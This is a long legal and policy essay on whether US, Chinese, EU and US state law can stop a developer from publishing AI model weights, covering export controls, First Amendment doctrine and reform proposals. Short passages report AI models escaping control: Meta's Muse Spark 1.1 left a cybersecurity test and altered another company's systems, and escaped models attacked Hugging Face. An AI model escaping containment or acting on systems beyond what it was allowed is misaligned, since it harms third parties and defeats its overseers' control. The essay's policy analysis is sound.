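An American company that wanted to store the weights of a very advanced model on a customer's servers in Brazil would have needed a licence, and would probably not have got one. If it had posted the weights on Hugging Face instead, the customer could have downloaded them without anyone needing a licence.

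A cautious release could therefore have faced more regulation than one open to everyone. Meta shared the first LLaMA only with approved researchers, and a release of that kind would probably not count as publication. A company that sent a model above the threshold to a hundred vetted laboratories abroad might have broken the law, but it would not have done so by giving the model to everyone.

The bureau left open weights out because it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of publication, such as outside safety research and specialized products from small companies, outweighed the risks for the time being. It promised to keep monitoring those risks.

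Most of these reasons depended on the state of AI in January 2025, so the bureau could have changed its mind as open models improved. The regulations already control files that are ready to make gun parts on an automated machine, even after someone posts them online. Commerce could have written a similar rule for weights, although that would have raised questions about free speech.

Another note to the entry allowed one company's release to loosen the control on everyone else. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a stronger one was free to download. That is sensible, but it would have let the developer most willing to publish decide where the control began.

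The control never affected anyone in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it was rescinding the whole rule. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule had "stifled American innovation".

### The directive to Anthropic

A year later, the Commerce Department used export law against a company that was keeping its weights secret. On June 12, 2026, the department sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models that Anthropic hosted for customers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it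 switched off both models for all customers, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce uses it to notify one company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Commerce does not have to publish a rule or give advance warning.

The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

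A more basic dispute was whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review, this reply is unconvincing because Commerce does not count showing a program's object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

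The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23. Commerce ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models.

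If Commerce sent a similar letter to a company that was about to publish its weights, the company could not use the argument about hosted access, because weights are the technology itself and giving them to a foreigner is probably an export. The company would rely on section 734.7 instead. Once the weights are public, they fall outside the regulations, so the letter no longer restricts them.

Commerce might answer that the weights are still secret when the company uploads them, so putting them on a site with foreign users is an unlicensed export. The company could then quote the 2025 rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security said that not requiring a licence for open weights was "consistent with its general practice". The June letter did not settle this because Anthropic was not trying to publish.

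The company seems to have the better argument under the present text, but many companies would obey such a letter rather than risk prosecution. The letter would work only if officials learned of the plan in time, and a developer determined to publish could upload the file before they sent it.

### China's draft export list

China may go further than the United States did. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding advanced AI to a list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the licence requirement would cover a model's weights if the model met any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

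The draft excludes technology that is already public, so Moonshot would not need a licence for the copies of Kimi K3 it has already released. A new model's weights are still secret when the developer decides to publish them, so the draft seems to let the state decide whether the first release may go ahead. The United States expressly gave up that power in its own control.

China may not intend to refuse many export licences. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. If every open-weight release received an automatic licence, the requirement would serve more to record releases than to prevent them.

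Until the ministry adopts a final list, interim rules already require companies to register covered exports in advance. The registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk, but it is uncertain whether publishing weights counts as an export under those rules. The draft also gives developers a reason to publish sooner, because a model they publish before the final list takes effect will already be public.

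According to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the draft would also ban outright the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. A general model capable of such attacks might fall under the ban, and an automatic licence would then not help its developer.

Chinese companies have become more careful since the announcement. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. This is some evidence that even a draft can affect a decision to publish. But Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, and Ding and Anderson do not report that the ministry told it to withhold the weights.

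### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies place on the European market, whether free or paid. Developers must document each model for regulators and businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53 exempts open-source models from the documentation duties but not from the other two. A model qualifies if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence would therefore not qualify, but Apache 2.0 would.

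A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese thresholds, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The difference matters for open weights because the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by ChinaTalk. That is above the European threshold but well below the others.

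The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. None of these duties directly forbids publication. A developer could argue that it had tested the model, found the remaining risk acceptable and was therefore free to release the weights.

Like the American control, the EU's code of practice protects a model's weights from other people only for as long as the owner wants. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires them to secure the weights only until they publish or delete them, and it drops this requirement for a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

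The European Commission can overrule an owner's decision to publish. Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has allowed it to request that a developer restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion. A small developer might be unable to pay even €15 million, and one outside Europe might refuse to pay.

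Article 93 would work best against a staged release like the one Z.ai used for GLM-5.3. If a developer first offered a model with systemic risk as a hosted service in Europe, the model would already be on the market when the Commission learned how dangerous it was. The Commission could then order the developer not to publish the weights.

It is less clear that the Commission could stop a developer whose first release was the weights. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and the developer has not done that before the release. The developer's duties to assess and reduce risk begin earlier, and the Commission might argue that its powers do too. To use them in time, it would have to learn of the plan before the release.

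An order issued after publication could make the developer delete the file from its own pages, but even an order to "recall" the model could not recover copies already downloaded. The order would also cover only the European market, so the developer could keep offering the weights elsewhere, and Europeans could get them there fairly easily.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and puts fuller duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so releasing weights counts as deployment. A large developer must publish a safety framework. It must also publish a report on each new model by the day it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents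 to the state.

The law addresses theft much as trade-secret law does. A developer's framework must describe how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized transfer. The developer must also report critical incidents, which include unauthorized access to the weights that leads to death or injury. If the developer itself publishes the weights and someone dies as a result, the access was authorized, so the developer would have to report the death only if another part of the definition applied, such as the part covering catastrophic harm.

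SB 53 gives some legal force to a company's promises. A large developer must comply with the framework it has published, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework ruled out publishing models above a certain danger level, publishing one anyway would break the law. But the developer can rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The largest companies could also easily afford a $1 million penalty for a release they badly want.

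New York came closer to forbidding dangerous releases. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a model, including one with open weights, if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and followed California's approach of requiring published frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

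Illinois' SB 315 adds audits by outside auditors, who can discover that a company has ignored its own safety procedures when a regulator reading the company's reports might miss it. But auditing a company's procedures is different from deciding whether it may release a model. A company could follow all its own procedures, pass the audit and publish a dangerous model because those procedures allowed it.

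Unlike these laws, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to make a model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. The state laws that followed kept the idea that developers should assess such risks but let them decide what to do about the results.

Reporting duties can still influence a release, because a company that has to describe a model's dangers in public may hesitate to publish the weights. But they do little to stop a developer that is willing to disclose the dangers and publish anyway.

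### Federal testing of open weights

The US government tests some advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and major developers to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

President Trump ordered a further programme in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners.

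The order does not mention open weights, so it neither includes nor excludes models whose developers plan to publish them. It specifies that nothing in its section on testing authorizes a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. If the agency's tests revealed a dangerous ability, officials could ask the developer to wait, but this order would not let them require it.

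Journalists have reported an exemption from US testing for open-weight models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that White House officials told American companies at a private meeting on August 4 that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that it covers American open-weight models. The White House had no plans to publish the testing framework, so outsiders could not check its terms.

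Legally, the exemption changes little, since a developer could already decline a voluntary test. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme is voluntary "in name only" because a company that refuses has to worry about export controls or some other retaliation. The letter to Anthropic, ten days after the executive order, makes that worry reasonable. If he is right, the exemption spares companies that publish their weights the pressure to submit to testing that companies with closed weights still face.

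MacCarthy gives Meta as an example. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped from a cybersecurity test because of a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse it from the same testing.

The government could test an open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the objection that testing the safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, for instance through distillation.

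The US government can test a model without the developer's consent once its weights are public. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, for example. The results of such tests can show hospitals and software companies what to prepare for, but they come too late to affect the release. As of November 2026, the government had not restricted the use of published Chinese models. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose which of these models they used.

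The table sets out what each law or programme could do about an owner's decision to publish.

| Law or programme | Trigger | Applies before or after release | Power to forbid publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control on weights, ECCN 4E091 (rescinded in May 2025) | Export of unpublished weights from a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Before | No, it excluded published weights |
| US "is informed" letter | Notice from the Commerce Department to one company | Before | Doubtful and untested |
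| China's draft export list | Export of weights that meet any of three tests, or of certain attack tools | Before | Probably, if adopted, though open-source exports may get automatic licences |
| China's interim registration | Export of a technology on the draft list | Before | No |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Safety duties before and after; orders mainly after the model is on the market | Yes, within the EU, but perhaps not before a first release |
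| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Both | No, but a large developer can pay a penalty for breaking its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Both | No, the final version dropped it |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Both | No |
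| US testing under Executive Order 14409 | A developer volunteers a model with advanced hacking abilities; open weights reportedly exempt | Before | No |

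## Could a law forbid publication, and should it?

No American law clearly lets officials stop a developer from publishing its own weights, but Congress could probably write one, since it has already forbidden some people to disclose their own inventions and ideas. The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment, though it is unclear whether its protection of speech covers a file of numbers. Whether Congress should act is also disputed, but none of the main proposals would ban open-weight models altogether.

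### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the federal government keep an invention secret even if the inventor developed it privately and wants to sell it. The Patent Office shows the Defense Department and other agencies applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can keep renewing it. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

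In 1978 a group of inventors in Seattle received such an order for a cheap device that scrambled voices on radios and telephones. They had developed it without government money. They protested in the press, and the government lifted the order after about six months.

An inventor can claim compensation for losses caused by a secrecy order. A law against publishing weights could also offer compensation, which would address the complaint that one company is paying for everyone else's safety. The amounts might be modest, because a developer that could not publish its weights could still sell access to the model.

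The Act would not cover an open-weight release because it applies only to people who seek a patent. A developer needs no patent to publish its weights, and a patent application for a training method would not normally include the weights file. The patent system also lets officials see inventions before publication, but no American law requires a developer to submit its weights for inspection before uploading them.

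### Restricted data and the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing nuclear material, or on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design alone may not publish it, even if no official has ever seen it. Someone who discloses restricted data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens.

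In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the *Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, the case that Bostrom and colleagues use to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the bomb's mechanism from public sources and interviews. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, accepted that the article was not a guide to building a bomb at home but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He issued a preliminary injunction because he considered it less serious to restrict the magazine's freedom by mistake than to allow an article that might contribute to nuclear war.

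About six months later, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the *Progressive* ran the article that November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so it is a weak precedent. The case does show that an American judge was willing to stop a private publisher because the harm might be irreversible, and that an injunction against one publisher keeps information secret only until another publishes it.

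Congress could create a similar category for weights, but it would be harder to define. An official can usually recognize restricted data from its subject, but nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at its weights. Officials would have to test the model, and they might miss an ability. The government could argue that a model able to describe a working bomb already contains restricted data, but that would stretch the Act and would not help with models whose dangers lie in biology or hacking.

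Comparing model weights with nuclear bomb designs gives one reason to control weights more strictly and one reason to control them less. A capable hacking model can be used with little more than computers, whereas building a bomb from a design also takes uranium or plutonium, which governments guard. But a ban on publishing a general-purpose model would also deprive hospitals, universities and small companies of it, while the public loses almost nothing when a bomb design is kept secret.

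### Is a file of weights speech?

American courts first ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity, then whether it protects that activity against a particular law. Their cases about code have mostly involved code that people can read.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and wanted to publish it. Export rules required a licence, which the State Department refused. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, because cryptographers use source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to explain their ideas precisely. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the case became moot first. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other judges still cite it.

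In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website challenged the export rules that restricted doing so. The Sixth Circuit decided that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The court did not decide whether the rules were valid and sent that question back to the lower court.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit rejected the common reading of both cases as establishing that "code is speech". Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who were not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. Anyone who claims its protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates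 ideas. Defense Distributed lost because it had not described its files in enough detail to show this.

The court's reasoning would matter for weights because the court considered how people use the code and did not accept that code is speech merely because somebody could learn from it. The court observed, using an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that nobody has a constitutional right to kick someone in the shins, even though doing so is an excellent way to explain shin-kicking.

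The ruling may be overturned. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and argues that the appeals courts now disagree. According to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, after the Court asked for a response. The justices have not yet decided whether to take the case.

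### The argument that weights are functional

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean by reading them. People distribute weights mainly so that a computer can run the model. He concludes that weights are instructions to a machine and that sharing them is generally not speech, though academic papers and readable code about the model may be speech.

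He allows for exceptions. A developer might publish weights to protest regulation, and the act would then carry a message. The state could still forbid publication if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary. Users may also have a right to express themselves with AI, but most can do so through a hosted service without the weights.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights and that even specialists needed months to begin to understand how a medium-sized model works internally. Henderson and Lemley's case against copyright in weights also relies on the weights being functional and having no human author. The legal tests differ, but a developer that lost the copyright argument for these reasons would find it harder to argue that the weights are its speech.

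A developer could reply that researchers learn from weights, and may send each other modified files because no description would be as exact. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit presumed that even object code can communicate ideas between programmers. It still upheld the restriction on the program at issue, which unlocked encrypted DVDs.

The reply seems strongest when a university publishes a small model with an explanation of what particular weights do, and it is much weaker when a company releases a large model for customers to run. A law limited to the most capable models would mostly affect company releases like these, so Rozenshtein's argument probably holds for such a law.

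### Stopping speech in advance

If a court did treat weights as speech, the result would depend on why the state had restricted them. Lawfare has also published the opposing view, that language models are pure speech and that a law restricting them must meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. The table applies three possible rulings to a hypothetical law that forbids publication only if a model could substantially help someone make a mass-casualty weapon.

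| How the court sees the release | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Not speech | A rational reason for the law | The law survives |
| Partly speech, but the law targets what the weights do | An important interest, and no greater burden on speech than it requires (intermediate scrutiny) | The law probably survives if the tests are sound |
| Pure speech | A compelling interest and the least restrictive way to serve it (strict scrutiny) | Uncertain |

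A requirement to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional when it applies to speech. In the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing documents that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Two of the justices in the majority would have required proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

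That standard is hard to apply to weights. Publication is irreversible, but the harm depends on what somebody later does with the model, perhaps after months of retraining. If a court demanded proof that a particular release would surely and immediately cause a disaster, the government would almost never win, even if the model had a serious chance of causing one.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections either way. A court could then find that weights are speech without necessarily striking the system down.

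The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If it wants to forbid the film, it must go to court itself and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. The withdrawn opinion in Bernstein's case faulted the encryption rules largely because they lacked such safeguards.

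The *Freedman* rules, applied to weights, would give an agency a deadline for testing a model. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could publish. If the agency objected, it would have to show a judge what the model could do, probably in a closed hearing. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave the company none of these protections. It imposed a restriction immediately, and anyone who objected had to sue.

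A drawback of these safeguards is that a short deadline could expire before the testers found a dangerous ability, because experiments with novices are slow. A law could reduce this risk by counting the deadline from the day the developer has given the agency both the weights and its own test results, so that a developer could not benefit from withholding evidence.

### The case against a ban

Nvidia's July 2026 letter, which more than 270 organizations had signed by August 3, accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". It concedes that a developer loses control of the weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes prohibiting open weights, partly because closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If most of society relies on a few closed models, one failure can affect many people at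 once.

The signatories want safeguards against demonstrated harms. They also ask the government to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, give researchers and start-ups more computing power, and avoid premature restrictions that would drive development abroad.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, stresses liberty as well as competition. It argues that cybersecurity worries apply to AI in general, so policy should not favour closed models over open ones. It also warns that a top-down approach could let a government interfere with people's access to information. It considers restrictions on open models a greater danger at present than the models themselves.

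These are good reasons not to ban open weights as a category. They are less persuasive against restricting a specific model that has failed a test for biological weapons risk, a case neither text discusses. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense when a developer can correct its product afterwards. But a developer cannot recall published weights, and the first demonstrated harm might be the disaster the law should have prevented.

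### Testing, tiers and a limit on the worst models

Dario Amodei also rejected a ban in his reply, which Anthropic published three days after the letter. Some US officials had reportedly considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei wrote that this would mainly protect American AI companies from competition and would not stop misuse, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

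He prefers three targeted measures. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he thinks cannot overtake American developers without them. It should also deter large-scale distillation of American models. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for dangers in hacking and biology and for misalignment (behaviour that doesn't fit its developers' intentions). He would accept the test results on whether open models are more dangerous, and mentions research that might make open weights safer.

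Action against distillation would strengthen a developer's control over its model without limiting its freedom to publish the weights. Compulsory testing, a public-law control, could limit that freedom if a bad result had consequences. Amodei does not say what would happen to an open model that failed. If the developer could still publish it, the test would serve only as a warning to the public. Otherwise, the proposal would ban some releases, though this ban would be much narrower than the one the letter opposes.

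Critics noticed how much his position could restrict. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so a rule that made publication difficult would hurt it less than its competitors. That is a reason for someone independent to set the tests, but it doesn't show that the tests are a bad idea.

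Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give the clearest argument for withholding the most dangerous models in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare such models to the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, yet both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to want the same for dangerous AI. On this view, nobody should publish the weights of a model that could help a small group make a weapon of mass destruction, because no later policy could recall them. The argument applies only to models with that ability, which most open-weight models lack.

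A tiered release law might let anyone publish a model below a certain level of ability, require independent tests above that level, and limit the most dangerous models to hosted access or approved laboratories. Amodei mentions similar industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. DeepSeek already describes tiers, as do Tse and colleagues, but these are voluntary, so a developer can ignore them.

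The boundaries between tiers are hard to set. NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, points out that people make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models far smaller than those that such rules usually cover. Tiers based on size would miss this harm and might also cover harmless large models. Tiers based on tests would be more accurate, but they would have to change as researchers found better ways to retrain old models, and a model could move into a stricter tier after its weights were public.

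### A reward for publishing

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* is about developers that publish too little, a problem that a ban on publication does not address.

The leading American companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats without penalties for collusion. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative research organization, supports granting it on the condition that companies using it release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

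The institute is mainly concerned that developers are choosing Chinese models because American releases are too irregular to plan around. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The institute thinks this creates risks for users, citing a 2025 CAISI study in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for the American models. In the same study, OpenAI's gpt-oss was at least as hard to hijack as any of DeepSeek's models, so publishing a model's weights does not by itself make it easy to hijack.

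This proposal would give a company like the one in Case B above a reason to publish without requiring the government to estimate what the public gained. It would also make publication depend on someone else's judgement of the risk. But a company that declined the bargain could still publish dangerous weights, so the proposal would not replace a legal limit on publication. The institute also accepts that suitable models may be rare, because each would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and of little use to competitors who wanted to copy the company's best work.

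A safe harbour could also protect developers who agree to withhold a dangerous model unless a majority favours publishing it. Otherwise, a competitor or customer might accuse them of conspiring to restrict supply. If Congress expressly protected such agreements, it would have to prevent companies from using safety as an excuse to keep cheap models off the market.

### Bills before Congress

In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill treats giving others access to a model as deployment, so it would cover an open-weight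 release.

Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) lists a newer proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which followed hacks by AI models that had escaped their developers' control. OpenAI could shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, but no shutdown order could reach every copy of a model whose weights were public. If a model's owner wanted to release its weights, a kill switch could therefore contain the model only if another rule prevented the release.

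### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about how dangerous current models are. Cato refers to the greater risk "right now", and Amodei relies on testing to show whether open models pose a higher risk. Cato and the letter's signatories would find publication much harder to defend if a test showed that a model could guide a novice through making a deadly virus. If repeated tests showed that open models gave little practical help, even after expert retraining, the case for licensing them would weaken. The available evidence supports concern about hacking more clearly than concern about biology.

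Another objection is that American law could not stop foreign developers from publishing equivalent weights. NTIA notes that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers did not impose similar limits, and Cato and the Manhattan Institute fear that restrictions would leave the market to China. This objection is strong when people can already download a comparable Chinese model, but weaker when the American model is well ahead.

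China may also impose limits. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) observed in July that the US and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrain open weights. China's commerce ministry published its draft export list in October. Amodei thinks the two countries could cooperate on biological weapons, because an engineered virus would threaten China too. If he is right, an agreement limited to that danger would have a better chance than one covering hacking, which both governments practise.

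Some of the disagreement is about who should have to prove what, so it would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Under the industry letter's approach, regulators would wait for demonstrated harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have put the burden of proof on developers of large models. According to Lawfare, a developer would have had to certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers or else take precautions that would probably be impossible with open weights. The *Freedman* safeguards would place the burden on the state.

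A law could make the developer pay for safety tests and hand over the results, which seems fair because the developer knows the model best and expects to profit from it. The state could then have to justify forbidding the release, since a ban would take away the developer's freedom and other people's benefits. This would let some dangerous models through when the evidence was unclear. Making the developer prove safety would stop more of them, but it would also stop harmless ones, because current tests are much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out.

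The two sides fear different kinds of concentrated power. The industry letter warns against a few companies controlling access to AI, and Cato warns against the government controlling it. Amodei's greatest concern is that an authoritarian state will use powerful AI for military superiority or repression, and he thinks it hardly matters whether that state's models have open weights. A ban on publication would not stop a government from training a model in secret for its own army.

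Recent events give some basis for fearing government control. The June letter to Anthropic took effect without a hearing, and Faegre Drinker's briefing reports that a court struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. An agency with power over every important release could use it to punish a critic or protect a favoured firm. Published criteria and quick access to a judge would make such abuse harder. They would do less to limit the companies' power, since the companies would still hold the only copies of any model the agency barred them from publishing.
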